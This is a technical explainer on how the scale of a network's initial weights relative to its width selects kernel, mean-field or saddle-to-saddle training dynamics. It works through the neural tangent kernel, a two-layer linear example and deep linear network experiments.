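# Three training regimes of large neural networks set by the scale of the initial weights: kernel, mean-field and saddle-to-saddle

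## Initial weight variance, width and the three regimes in outline

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the function fits a set of examples. The size of the initial weights, relative to the size of the network, strongly affects how training proceeds, and theorists distinguish three regimes. In the kernel regime, the initial weights are large, and a wide network fits its data while each weight hardly changes and behaves much like a linear model. In the saddle-to-saddle regime, the initial weights are small and must first grow a great deal, so the error stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, a pattern that may repeat several times. The mean-field regime lies at the critical scale between these two.

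### The network, its loss and the saddle at zero

A fully connected network takes a vector x of n₀ numbers, multiplies it by a matrix W_1, applies a fixed function φ to every entry of the result, multiplies by W_2, and so on:

f(x; θ) = W_L φ(W_(L−1) φ(… φ(W_1 x)))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and the depth L is the number of weight matrices, so a two-layer network has L = 2. The vectors between the matrices are the hidden layers, and their entries are the neurons. The width w is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and it is the same for every hidden layer unless stated otherwise. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If φ leaves its input unchanged, the network reduces to the matrix product W_L···W_1 and is called a deep linear network. It can represent only linear functions of x, but its output is a polynomial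 of degree L in the weights, so training it is a nonlinear problem. Much of the theory starts with deep linear networks.

The loss ℒ(θ) measures how badly the network fits the training examples (x_i, y_i). A standard choice is half the sum of the squares of the errors f(x_i; θ) − y_i. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts η∇ℒ(θ) from the weights, where η is the learning rate. Most theorems concern gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇ℒ(θ). Each weight starts as an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ².

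Gradient flow stops only where the gradient is zero, which happens at a global minimum but also at a saddle, where the loss still decreases in some direction. The point θ = 0 is a saddle. The smallest example is a network with two weights a and b and output abx, trained on one example with x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its derivatives, b(ab − 1) and a(ab − 1), are both zero at a = b = 0. Moving both weights to the same small value s lowers the loss to ½(1 − s²)², while moving them in opposite directions raises it. The same holds for larger linear networks. The derivative with respect to one matrix contains the product of all the others, which is zero at the origin, but some small weights lower the loss unless the zero function is already the best fit.

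This saddle is flatter in deeper networks. With L = 2 it is strict, meaning that the loss has negative curvature in at least one direction. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) points out that in deeper linear networks all derivatives up to order L − 1 vanish at the origin. Gradient flow therefore takes much longer to escape.

### The neural tangent kernel

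Following millions of weights one by one is hopeless, but the outputs obey a compact equation. For a network with a single output and the squared loss, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i K(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), with K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). K(x, x_i) measures how strongly an error on example x_i affects the change in the output at x. The equation is exact at any width, but K depends on the weights, so it normally changes as they do.

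If K stays constant, the vector r of errors on the training examples obeys a linear equation with the solution r(t) = e^(−tK) r(0), where K now means the matrix of values K(x_i, x_j). The error along each eigenvector of this matrix decays exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training error goes to zero without passing a saddle or reaching a plateau.

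A constant kernel also restricts what the network can learn. The gradients ∇_θ f(x) at the start of training act as a fixed list of features, and training only changes how they are combined. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) describes how gradient flow finds, among all functions that fit the data, the one closest to the initial function in a norm defined by the initial kernel. The architecture and the initial scale therefore fix this norm independently of the data. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that the NTK becomes constant as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, for smooth φ and their particular scaling of the weights, but other scalings do not give this result.

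### Why the variance has to follow the width

A neuron above the first hidden layer sums w terms, each a weight times the output of a neuron below. If those outputs are of order one, the sum has a variance of about wσ². With σ² = 0.01, this variance is about 1 at width 100 and about 100 at width 10,000. The effect of a given σ² therefore depends on the width, so researchers usually write σ² = w^(−γ), where a larger exponent γ means smaller weights. The value 0.01 corresponds to γ = 1 at width 100 and to γ = 1/2 at width 10,000.

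A deep linear network has w^(L−1) paths between one input and one output, and each path contributes a product of L weights, which has variance σ^(2L). The sum of these products therefore has variance w^(L−1)σ^(2L) = w^(L−1−γL). This stays bounded as the width grows only if γ is at least 1 − 1/L, which is where Jacot, Ged and colleagues start their range. A similar count, with one weight missing from each path because the NTK is built from derivatives with respect to the weights, gives the NTK an average initial size of L·w^((1−γ)(L−1)). This size grows with the width for γ < 1, stays at L for γ = 1 and shrinks to zero for γ > 1.

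Much of the difference between the regimes follows from that formula. When the kernel is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data but too small to change the kernel. When the kernel is close to zero, the outputs can hardly change until the weights have grown, and by then the kernel is very different from the initial one.

### A regime is a statement about a limit

The exponent γ describes a family of networks, whose training is studied in the limit of large width w with γ fixed. A single network does not have a well-defined γ. For example, a network with width 100 and σ² = 0.0001 fits γ = 2 with variance 1/w², but it also fits γ = 1 with variance 0.01/w. This ambiguity matters in practice because, as Jacot, Ged and colleagues observe, such a constant factor can strongly affect training at γ = 1.

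The boundaries between regimes are sharp only at infinite width. At finite width one regime blends into the next, and when Jacot, Ged and colleagues trained networks to fill in missing matrix entries, the transition became steeper as the networks became wider. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, defend such limits by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which is derived for infinitely many particles but still describes real gases well. How closely a finite network matches its limit depends on the scaling. According to Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, ordinary networks of practical width deviated from their kernel limit in earlier experiments, whereas networks in the maximal update parametrisation (µP), which extends the critical scale to deep networks,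 reach their infinite-width behaviour at realistic sizes.

One can also take a limit at fixed width by multiplying all the initial weights by an amplitude ε and letting ε go to zero. Jacot, Ged and colleagues treat this as the case γ = ∞ and prove their theorem about training dynamics in this limit. They conjecture that every γ > 1 leads to similar behaviour.

### Setting the scale with an output multiplier

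An experimenter can multiply the network's output by a constant α instead of changing the initial weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, did this to show that the kernel can stay nearly constant even in networks that are not very wide. When α is large, the weights need to move only by an amount of order 1/α to fit the data. Simon and colleagues repeated one of the paper's experiments with a two-layer ReLU network of width 200, trained to match a network with three hidden neurons. At α = 0.1, with the output also multiplied by 1/200, the weight vectors grew and gathered around the three target directions. At α = 30 they barely moved, although the loss fell.

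For many networks, changing the multiplier is equivalent to changing the weight scale. This holds when f(x; cθ) = c^L f(x; θ), meaning that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. Woodworth and colleagues note that linear and ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, satisfy this condition. Biases, constants that a layer adds to the inputs of its neurons, break this relation because a bias in a later layer passes through fewer than L matrices.

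Now start gradient flow at cθ₀ and write the weights as θ(t) = c·u(t). The output is c^L f(x; u), which is the output of a network that starts at θ₀ and has the multiplier α = c^L. Let G(u) = ℒ(cu) be the loss of this second network. The chain rule gives ∇G(u) = c∇ℒ(cu), and hence

du/dt = (1/c) dθ/dt = −(1/c)∇ℒ(cu) = −(1/c²)∇G(u).

The second network follows its own gradient flow at 1/c² times the usual speed. The same holds for gradient descent with finite steps, where a learning rate of η for the scaled weights corresponds to η/c² for the network with the multiplier. In a network of depth 3, halving all the initial weights is the same as multiplying the output by 1/8 and using four times the learning rate. Without that adjustment, the two networks would train at different speeds, and comparing them after the same number of steps would be misleading. *Statistical Properties of Training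 & Generalization* (2026) therefore treats the regime of an infinitely wide network as depending on initial scale, learning rate and width together.

The rule translates between conventions that look unrelated. For two layers, c² = α, so unit-variance weights with an output multiplier of 1/w correspond to σ² = 1/w, or γ = 1. Chizat and colleagues identify this scaling as critical. A multiplier of 1/√w corresponds to γ = 1/2, inside the kernel range. At general depth, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler draw weights of variance 1 and divide each sum by the square root of its number of terms. In a linear network this gives α = (n₀w^(L−1))^(−1/2), which converts to γ = 1 − 1/L, the largest initial scale in the range. Time then runs faster by a factor of the L-th root of n₀w^(L−1). The square root in the appendix of Jacot, Ged and colleagues is correct only for L = 2.

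Experiments agree with the conversion. Atanasov and colleagues divided the outputs of µP networks by a factor D and searched for the largest learning rate at which training remained stable. For large D, this learning rate grew as D^(2/L). Dividing by D means c = D^(−1/L), so the conversion turns a constant learning rate for small initial weights into one proportional to D^(2/L).

Large initial weights also produce a large random output, which training first has to undo. Chizat and colleagues therefore assume that the initial output stays bounded as the scale grows. Atanasov and colleagues subtract the output of a frozen copy of the initial network, so the output starts at exactly zero.

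### The three regimes side by side

Jacot, Ged and colleagues divided the training of deep linear networks into three regimes according to γ, using the distances from the initial weights to the nearest global minimum and the nearest saddle. *Phase Diagram for Two-layer ReLU Neural Networks at Infinite-width Limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2021) similarly divides the training of two-layer ReLU networks into linear, critical and condensed regimes.

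The names of the regimes vary between papers. "Lazy" nearly always means the kernel regime, but "rich" is ambiguous. Simon and colleagues use it for infinitely wide networks whose features change, which includes the mean-field regime, while *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses it as a synonym for saddle-to-saddle training. The theory of small initial weights is still limited compared with that of large ones, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

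The table describes the regimes for deep linear networks. Its descriptions of the loss curves are based partly on training runs by Jacot, Ged and colleagues with depth 4 and widths 10, 100 and 1000, and its last row depends on their conjecture about γ > 1.

| Regime | Initial scale, σ² = w^(−γ) | NTK during training | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1 − 1/L ≤ γ < 1 | Stays almost constant | Exponential fall; plateaus disappear as the width grows |
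| Mean-field | γ = 1 | Changes by an amount comparable to its initial size | Plateaus can occur; their length hardly depends on the width |
| Saddle-to-saddle | γ > 1 | Starts near zero and reaches a finite size, so its relative change has no upper limit as the width grows | Plateaus and sudden drops; the plateaus lengthen as the width grows |

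## A two-layer linear network with one input and one output

The smallest wide network that can train in all three regimes has one input, w hidden neurons, one output and no nonlinearity. The vector b holds the weights from the input to the hidden neurons, and a holds the weights from the hidden neurons to the output, so the network computes f(x) = (a·b)x. It trains on a single example with x = 1 and a target y > 0. Its output on this example is f = a·b, and the loss is ½(y − f)². All 2w weights start as independent draws with variance σ². With w = 1 this is the two-weight network of the previous section. More data would add little, because Xu and Ziyin (2024) proved in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* that gradient flow on any set of inputs along one line is the same as gradient flow on one suitably chosen example.

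### The kernel and the conserved product

The derivative of f with respect to a is b, and the other way round. Gradient flow is therefore

da/dt = (y − f) b, db/dt = (y − f) a,

and the product rule gives

df/dt = a·(db/dt) + b·(da/dt) = K(y − f), with K = |a|² + |b|².

K is the NTK, which with one example is a single number. To follow f without following all the weights, one needs K as a function of f. Adding and subtracting the two equations for the weights gives

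d(a + b)/dt = (y − f)(a + b), d(a − b)/dt = −(y − f)(a − b).

So a + b and a − b keep their directions and change only in length. While f is below y, a + b grows and a − b shrinks at the same relative rate, so the product |a + b|·|a − b| stays constant. Since |a + b|² = K + 2f and |a − b|² = K − 2f, K² − 4f² is also constant.

At the start |a|² and |b|² are both close to σ²w, so K is close to 2σ²w. The output a·b is a sum of w terms with random signs and has a typical size of only σ²√w, which is smaller by a factor of √w. Dropping it gives K² − 4f² ≈ 4σ⁴w², or

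K ≈ 2√(f² + σ⁴w²).

Only the initial values here are approximate. At width 10,000, the initial K varies by about 1% between random draws.

With a single neuron, the conserved product is |a² − b²|, and the two weights move along a hyperbola that meets the curve ab = y only once in the quadrant where both weights are positive. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) concludes that, for positive initial weights, the conserved value determines which of the infinitely many minima gradient flow reaches. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) describes how starting points with a = −b lead straight into the saddle at zero instead of to a minimum. A wide random network has practically no chance of starting there, because its |a + b|² is a sum of thousands of positive terms and stays within a few per cent of 2σ²w.

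### Three variances at width 10,000

The output now obeys an equation of its own, df/dt = 2(y − f)√(f² + σ⁴w²). Writing q = σ²w and R = √(y² + q²), the time it takes to get from 0 to f is

t = (1/2R) · ln[ y(q² + fy + R√(f² + q²)) / ((y − f) q (q + R)) ].

Setting w = 10,000 and y = 1 gives the following values.

| | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance σ² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
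| σ²w | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| K at the start (f = 0) | 200 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| K at the end (f = 1) | 200.01 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Time until f = 1/2 | 0.0035 | 0.33 | 4.95 |
| Growth factor of the length of a + b | 1.005 | 1.55 | 141 |
| Cosine of the angle between a and b at the end | 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

For γ = 1/2, K changes by 0.01 during training, while its initial value varies randomly by about 2. The error therefore decays exponentially, with a half-life of ln 2/200. Starting this column at f = 0 requires removing the initial output, which is typically as large as the target, 1, in a random draw. For γ = 1 and γ = 2, the typical initial outputs are 0.01 and 0.000001, which hardly matter.

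For γ = 1, K grows by 41%. Nothing in this figure depends on the width, since σ²w = 1 for every w.

The case γ = 2 starts near the saddle. While f is far below 1, a + b grows like e^t and the output follows f ≈ 0.0001·sinh(2t). It reaches 0.0001 at t = 0.44, 0.01 at t = 2.65 and 0.1 at t = 3.85. By then nearly four fifths of the wait for f = 1/2 has passed, and the loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.405. Another 2.2 time units take f from 0.1 to 0.9. Apart from the very beginning, this is the S-shaped curve that Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give for two equal small weights, with an initial product of σ²w/2. Their paper also solves the wide network for arbitrary initial weights. (The exponent in that general solution should have a 2 where they print a 4: near the end the error has to decay at the rate K, which is 2R.)

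The last row of the table describes what happens inside the network. Two independent random vectors with 10,000 entries are almost orthogonal, and Atanasov and colleagues use this to reduce the same network to two parameters. When |a| = |b|, the cosine of the angle between a and b is 2f/K, which equals f/√(f² + σ⁴w²). For γ = 1/2 the vectors remain almost orthogonal, so most of what the first layer passes on has no effect on the output. For γ = 2 the angle falls to 45 degrees when f equals σ²w, long before the loss visibly changes.

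Xu and Ziyin checked this alignment in networks of width 10,000, with unit-variance weights and output multipliers of 1/√w and 1/w, the counterparts of γ = 1/2 and γ = 1. The cosine hardly changed with the 1/√w multiplier but rose clearly with 1/w. ReLU, sigmoid and other nonlinear networks showed qualitatively similar behaviour. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on images of handwritten digits, neighbouring layers also aligned during training, unless the initial weights were large.

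### Learning rates and steps

The times in the table exaggerate the difference between the first two columns. If K is constant, each gradient descent step multiplies the error by 1 − ηK, so training is stable only for learning rates below 2/K. At the end of training, this limit is 0.01 for γ = 1/2, 0.71 for γ = 1 and 1 for γ = 2. With each learning rate set to a tenth of its limit, the first two networks reach f = 1/2 in three to five steps, and the third needs about 50. The kernel network is therefore faster in continuous time mainly because its gradients are larger. The third network's plateau remains even when the learning rates are scaled this way.

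Finite steps also break the conservation law. One step multiplies a + b by 1 + η(y − f) and a − b by 1 − η(y − f), so it multiplies the product of their lengths by 1 − η²(y − f)². This change is minor for small steps but becomes important when the learning rate is too large. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) studies the same network with y = 0 and the multiplier 1/√w, and identifies two important learning rates, 2/K and 4/K, where K is measured at the start. In the notation used here, one step with y = 0 changes K by ηf²(ηK − 4). At learning rates between these two values, the error grows at first because |1 − ηK| exceeds 1, but K also falls. Once K is below 2/η, the error can shrink again. This does not happen under gradient flow, and a network that would have kept its kernel under small steps can end with a much smaller one.

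### The size of the target

The regime depends on the ratio of σ²w to y, because the initial weights enter the formula for K only through σ²w, and f runs from 0 to y. If σ²w is much larger than y, the f² term is negligible throughout and K stays nearly constant. If σ²w is much smaller than y, K is close to 2f over most of the range of f, so the output grows at a rate proportional to its own size, starting near zero.

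Changing only the target has the same effect as changing the weights. With the initial weights from the middle column of the table, where σ²w = 1, a target of y = 0.01 takes K from 2 to 2.0001, the same relative change as for γ = 1/2. A target of y = 10,000 takes K from 2 to 20,000, the same relative change as for γ = 2. The exponent γ alone determines the regime only because the target is held fixed as the width grows. The ratio w^(1−γ)/y then goes to infinity for γ < 1, stays at 1/y for γ = 1 and goes to zero for γ > 1. An output multiplier α acts through the same ratio, because the part of the network before the multiplier has to output y/α instead of y.

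Xu and Ziyin arrive at the same comparison through the speed of learning. With equal unit learning rates, their solution has the time scale 1/√(y² + σ⁴w²). Their loss lacks the factor ½, so learning is twice as fast as here. They attribute the term y² in the squared speed to feature learning and the term σ⁴w² to kernel learning. The boundary also depends on the task when the network has many inputs and outputs. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, derive a matrix version of the formula for K, which compares σ²w with the singular values of the matrix that the network represents.

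Nam and colleagues call the general form of σ²w/y the weight-to-target ratio. To test it outside linear networks, they trained a network of depth 4 and width 512 with the smooth nonlinearity tanh on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from weights five times the usual size. The network showed grokking, meaning that it fitted the training images long before it did well on new ones. The delay became shorter when they enlarged the targets or shrank the inputs, the initial weights or the output, all of which lower the ratio. The experiment used the Adam optimiser and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, so it supports the direction of the effect more than the formula.

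If the entries of a and b have different variances, K starts at w times the sum of the variances, and σ²w in the formula becomes w times their average. One large layer is therefore enough to put the network in the kernel regime. The network doesn't need to be wide either. A single neuron with a = 10 and b = 0 initially outputs zero, and training raises K only from 100 to 100.02, while b moves to about 0.1 and a hardly moves. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve a neuron of this kind with many inputs. With equal unit learning rates, the length of its effective weight vector changes at a speed proportional to √(δ² + 4μ²), where μ is that length up to sign and δ is the conserved difference between the squared sizes of the layers. This is the same square root, with |δ| in place of 2σ²w. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) finds that the regime of larger two-layer linear networks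 also depends on the relative scale of the layers and on the architecture, as well as the overall scale.

Weights with δ = 0 are called balanced. In the wide network, the corresponding conserved quantity is the matrix aaᵀ − bbᵀ, whose two nonzero eigenvalues are close to σ²w and −σ²w for random initial weights of equal variance. Small random weights are therefore nearly balanced in absolute terms, and they stay so as they grow to their final size.

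### One saddle and a logarithmic wait

The gradient is zero only if f = y or if a and b are both zero. The network therefore has a single saddle, and its loss curve can have one plateau and one drop but not a sequence of them. A sequence requires at least two things that are learned at different speeds. The example also can't show which solution training favors, because all three networks in the table learn the same function, f(x) = x.

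The plateau is short considering how small the weights are. At the saddle the loss has curvature −y along the directions in which a and b grow together, so small weights grow exponentially from the start. For small σ²w the time until f = y/2 is about

(1/2y) · ln(2y/(σ²w)).

With y = 1, making the variance a hundred times smaller lengthens the wait by only 2.3 time units, and increasing γ from 2 to 3 at width 10,000 lengthens it from 4.95 to 9.6. This logarithmic growth is specific to two-layer networks, because deeper networks have a flatter saddle, where the wait grows as a power of the inverse weight size.

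## Deep linear networks of growing width

Unlike the one-input network of the previous section, which learns a single number, a linear network with several inputs and outputs learns a matrix, and it can learn different parts at different times. If the data leave some of the matrix undetermined, many solutions fit, and the initial weights can influence which one training finds. Jacot and colleagues defined the three regimes for networks of this kind, which have n₀ inputs and n_L outputs and multiply the input by the matrix A = W_L···W_1. The loss is ℒ(θ) = C(A), where C is a smooth convex function whose minimum is not at the zero matrix, and the width goes to infinity while L, n₀, n_L and γ stay fixed.

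### How large the initial weights can be

The initial variance of each entry of A is w^(L−1−γL), which stays bounded as the width w grows only if γ is at least the lower limit, 1 − 1/L. For example, with L = 4 and γ = 1/2, which is below the limit, the variance is w, so at width 1000 a typical entry starts with magnitude about 32. As the width grows, the entries tend to independent Gaussians of variance 1 if γ is at the limit, and to zero if γ is above it.

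This leaves only a narrow range of variances for the kernel regime in deep networks. The largest allowed variance exceeds the critical variance, 1/w, by a factor of w^(1/L). At width 1000, the factor is 32 for depth 2, 5.6 for depth 4 and only 2 for depth 10.

For every γ in the allowed range, the initial A is at a distance of order one from the nearest matrix that minimises C, so large initial weights don't give the network a better starting function. The exponent γ determines how far the weights must move to change the function by the required amount.

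### Distances to the nearest minimum and the nearest saddle

In these networks, every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle. According to Wendin and Altafini's survey, this holds for every differentiable convex C, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Jacot and colleagues could therefore describe the surroundings of the initial weights with two Euclidean distances in weight space, d_m to the nearest global minimum and d_s to the nearest saddle. Their Theorem 1 gives the following sizes for these distances as the width grows.

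| Exponent | Distance to the nearest minimum, d_m | Distance to the nearest saddle, d_s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/L ≤ γ < 1 | w^(−(1−γ)(L−1)/2), shrinks | w^((1−γ)/2), grows |
| γ = 1 | Order one | Order one |
| γ > 1 | Order one | w^(−(γ−1)/2), shrinks |

With high probability, the ratio of each distance to its formula stays between two positive bounds that don't depend on the width. The theorem also assumes that C has a minimum and that the set of minimising matrices has zero volume in the space of matrices. It covers only the starting point, so results about training need separate arguments.

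### Where the exponents come from

One way to reach a saddle is to set W_1 and W_L to zero, because the derivative with respect to any matrix then has at least one zero matrix as a factor. Setting only W_1 to zero is not enough, because the derivative with respect to W_1 contains every matrix except W_1. The two outer layers have (n₀ + n_L)w weights, each with a mean square of w^(−γ). The squared distance from the initial weights to this saddle is therefore about (n₀ + n_L)w^(1−γ), which gives the exponent in the table.

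No saddle is much closer than that. At a saddle, the derivative with respect to W_L is zero, but ∇C(A) is not, because A doesn't minimise C. This derivative is ∇C(A) times the transpose of W_(L−1)···W_1, so it can be zero only if that product maps some nonzero input to zero. At the start, a random W_1 multiplies the length of every input by about σ√w = w^((1−γ)/2), and the later layers don't map any of the input directions to zero either. Making the product map one of them to zero therefore requires a change in the weights of order w^((1−γ)/2).

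For γ < 1, the size of the NTK determines the distance to a minimum. The NTK is the squared length of the gradient of an output, so to first order, moving the weights by a distance d changes the output by at most d times the square root of the NTK. The output has to change by order one, and the NTK is of order w^((1−γ)(L−1)), so the weights have to move a distance of order w^(−(1−γ)(L−1)/2). Jacot and colleagues show that changing W_L alone is enough to reach a minimum at this distance.

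The first-order argument fails for γ > 1. To see why, add a change to every matrix and expand the product. Each term contains k changes and L − k of the original matrices. The original matrices multiply lengths by at most a factor of order w^((1−γ)/2), so if the total change has length d, the term is at most of order

d^k · w^((1−γ)(L−k)/2).

For γ < 1, the term with k = 1 is the first to reach order one as d grows, and it does so at the distance found above. For γ > 1, the original matrices shrink whatever they multiply, and only the term with k = L contains none of them. This term has size d^L, so d must be of order one and all the layers must change together. At γ = 1, no power of w remains and every term can contribute.

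The same comparison explains why the kernel stays nearly constant for γ < 1. W_1 scales each input direction by a factor of about w^((1−γ)/2), the same order as d_s. A move of length d_m therefore changes W_1 by a fraction of at most about d_m/d_s = w^(−(1−γ)L/2), which goes to zero as the width grows.

### Depth 4 and width 1000

For L = 4 and w = 1000, the formulas without their unknown constants give these values:

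| | γ = 3/4 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance σ² | 0.0056 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Average initial size of the NTK | 711 | 4 | 0.000000004 |
| d_m | 0.075 | 1 | 1 |
| d_s | 2.4 | 1 | 0.032 |
| d_s/d_m | 32 | 1 | 0.032 |

The separation is much weaker in narrow networks. At width 10, the ratio in the last row is 3.2 for γ = 3/4 and 0.32 for γ = 2, so neither kind of point is much closer than the other.

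The missing constants depend on the task. In a network with five inputs and five outputs, setting the outer layers to zero at γ = 1 moves the weights by √10, or about 3.2. If the target matrix has singular values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the shortest weight vector that represents it has a squared length of 4(√10 + √20 + √30 + √40 + √50), so its length is about 10. Both numbers stay the same as the width grows, but a larger target raises only the second. As in the one-input network, the important quantity is the size of the initial weights relative to the target.

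The nearest saddle may also be away from the origin. The middle layers contain (L − 2)w² weights with a total squared length of about (L − 2)w^(2−γ), and the network can reach a saddle without changing them. With γ = 2 and the five inputs and outputs of the example, the network starts at a distance of 0.1 from a saddle but 1.4 from the origin. For γ between 1 and 2, the distance to the origin grows with the width. The individual matrices still have small singular values, at most about 2w^((1−γ)/2), but the starting point differs from that of the limit ε → 0, where the distance to the origin goes to zero.

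### Loss curves at three widths

Jacot and colleagues tested whether training follows this geometry by training networks of depth 4 and widths 10, 100 and 1000, with ten random seeds for each setting. The target was the 5 × 5 diagonal matrix with the singular values used above. They trained each network on 100 Gaussian inputs with exact outputs, using 50,000 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001.

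In the kernel regime, the loss fell exponentially at widths 100 and 1000, as expected, and the plateaus disappeared as the width grew. At the critical scale, even the wide networks approached a saddle early in training, and their plateaus were about as long at width 100 as at width 1000. In the saddle-to-saddle regime, the plateaus grew longer with width. Runs with different seeds became more alike in all three regimes.

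A plateau in the loss could be a saddle or just a region where the loss falls slowly, so Jacot and colleagues also tracked the gradient and the rank of A. The gradient shrank towards zero as training approached a plateau and grew again as training left it, as expected near a saddle. The sum of the singular values of A jumped at the same times as its rank. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain where such intermediate saddles come from by proving that a minimum of a narrow network remains a point of zero gradient when embedded in a wider one. In a linear network, the best rank-one fit is therefore a saddle if a higher rank would fit better.

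A rough estimate shows how strongly the plateau at the start should depend on width. The gradient for one matrix contains the other L − 1 matrices, each contributing a factor of about σ√w. Relative to its own size, the matrix therefore grows at a rate proportional to (σ√w)^(L−2), and the wait is proportional to

w^((γ−1)(L−2)/2).

With L = 4 and γ = 2, the wait is about ten times as long in a network ten times as wide. The estimate does not depend on width at γ = 1 or at L = 2, though at L = 2 the wait still grows logarithmically.

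These runs computed every gradient from the full training set. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random sample. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* compares the two methods in a network of depth 6 learning five singular values. With both methods, the network learned the values one after another from largest to smallest, but it took longer with stochastic gradient descent.

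### Filling in a matrix of rank one

In the first experiment, only one matrix fits the data, so all three regimes have the same solution. Matrix completion is a better test of whether they lead to different solutions. Jacot and colleagues multiplied two random vectors to make a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one and trained networks on 180 of its 900 entries (20%). The loss excludes the other 720 entries, but the test error depends on them. A matrix of rank one has only 59 free parameters, so the visible entries are enough in principle to recover the rest if training favours a low rank.

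Jacot and colleagues trained the networks for 20,000 steps, with seven seeds for each value of γ. They used a learning rate of 0.05 for γ > 1 and, for smaller γ, divided it by w^((1−γ)(L−1)), the factor by which the NTK grows with width. They counted only singular values above 0.1 towards the rank.

Networks in the kernel regime ended with almost full rank, and their test error was about the same as, or worse than, predicting zero for every entry. In the saddle-to-saddle regime, the test error approached zero. A larger width sharpened the transition and made the test error vary less within each regime.

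The failure of the kernel networks follows from their equations. For γ < 1 the NTK of a wide linear network is, on average, a constant times the identity, so A follows gradient flow on C directly:

dA/dt = −L·w^((1−γ)(L−1)) ∇C(A).

The loss doesn't depend on the hidden entries, so they keep their initial values. Above the lower limit of γ, these values are close to zero in a wide network, and the test error matches that of predicting zero. Exactly at the limit, they are random numbers of variance 1. The true entries also have a mean square of 1, since each is a product of two standard Gaussian numbers, so the expected error on the hidden entries is twice that of predicting zero. In both cases, the visible entries and the zeros or noise in the hidden entries form a matrix of nearly full rank.

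Under this equation, depth affects only the speed of training. A four-layer network in the kernel regime predicts the hidden entries no better than a program that adjusts each visible entry separately. But when the initial weights are small, the derivative of each weight depends on the weights in the other layers, and changing one row or column of a low-rank product also changes hidden entries. If training first finds a good rank-one fit, the 180 visible entries can determine the hidden ones.

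### Which properties are proved

From these results, Jacot and colleagues listed the properties of each regime. Some of these properties rest on proofs by others. The constant-NTK theorem of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler covers only the lower limit of γ, and in 2020 Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to the rest of the kernel range. The table separates the proved properties from those that Jacot and colleagues observed or assumed.

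| Regime | Property | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The weights converge to a nearby minimum without approaching a saddle | Initial distances proved; absence of plateaus observed |
| Kernel | The loss decays exponentially if C is strictly convex | Follows from the constant NTK |
| Kernel | The NTK is constant in the limit | Proved |
| Kernel | Training has no low-rank bias | Follows from the constant NTK; also observed |
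| Mean-field | A constant factor in the variance can strongly affect training | Stated without proof |
| Mean-field | Plateaus occur, with a length that hardly depends on the width | Observed |
| Mean-field | The NTK changes by an amount comparable to its initial size | Stated without proof |
| Saddle-to-saddle | Training starts near a saddle and visits a sequence of them, passing closer in wider networks | Start proved; sequence conjectured and observed |
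| Saddle-to-saddle | Plateaus lengthen with the width, without limit | Observed; the limit is an extrapolation |
| Saddle-to-saddle | The change in the NTK is infinitely larger than its initial size | Follows from its initial size if training reaches a solution |
| Saddle-to-saddle | A greedy search for a low rank determines the learned matrix | Conjectured; low rank observed |

The saddle-to-saddle regime has the weakest support. Its entries assume that every γ > 1 behaves like the limit ε → 0, and even in that limit Jacot and colleagues proved only that training moves from the first saddle to the second. The matrix-completion results support the assumption, because the test error was low across the range above γ = 1 and not only for extremely small weights.

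For linear networks, γ = 1 is equivalent to µP, since the factors of √w that µP moves between the first and last layers cancel in the product. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues proved in *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* (2022) that training under µP converges to that of a fixed, infinitely wide linear network as the width grows. Their detailed proof covers three layers and one output. In continuous time, the infinite network converges exponentially to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. This result doesn't rule out a low-rank bias at γ = 1, because with one output every nonzero A has rank one.

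In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) let the number of inputs and the number of examples grow with the width. In their equations for the critical scale, the direct effect of finite width is inversely proportional to the ratio of width to number of inputs. This ratio was 2, 20 and 200 in the loss-curve experiment, which is consistent with the similar plateaus at widths 100 and 1000. They also found that the strength of feature learning does not depend on width under µP, but falls as one over the square root of the width under the scaling of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler.

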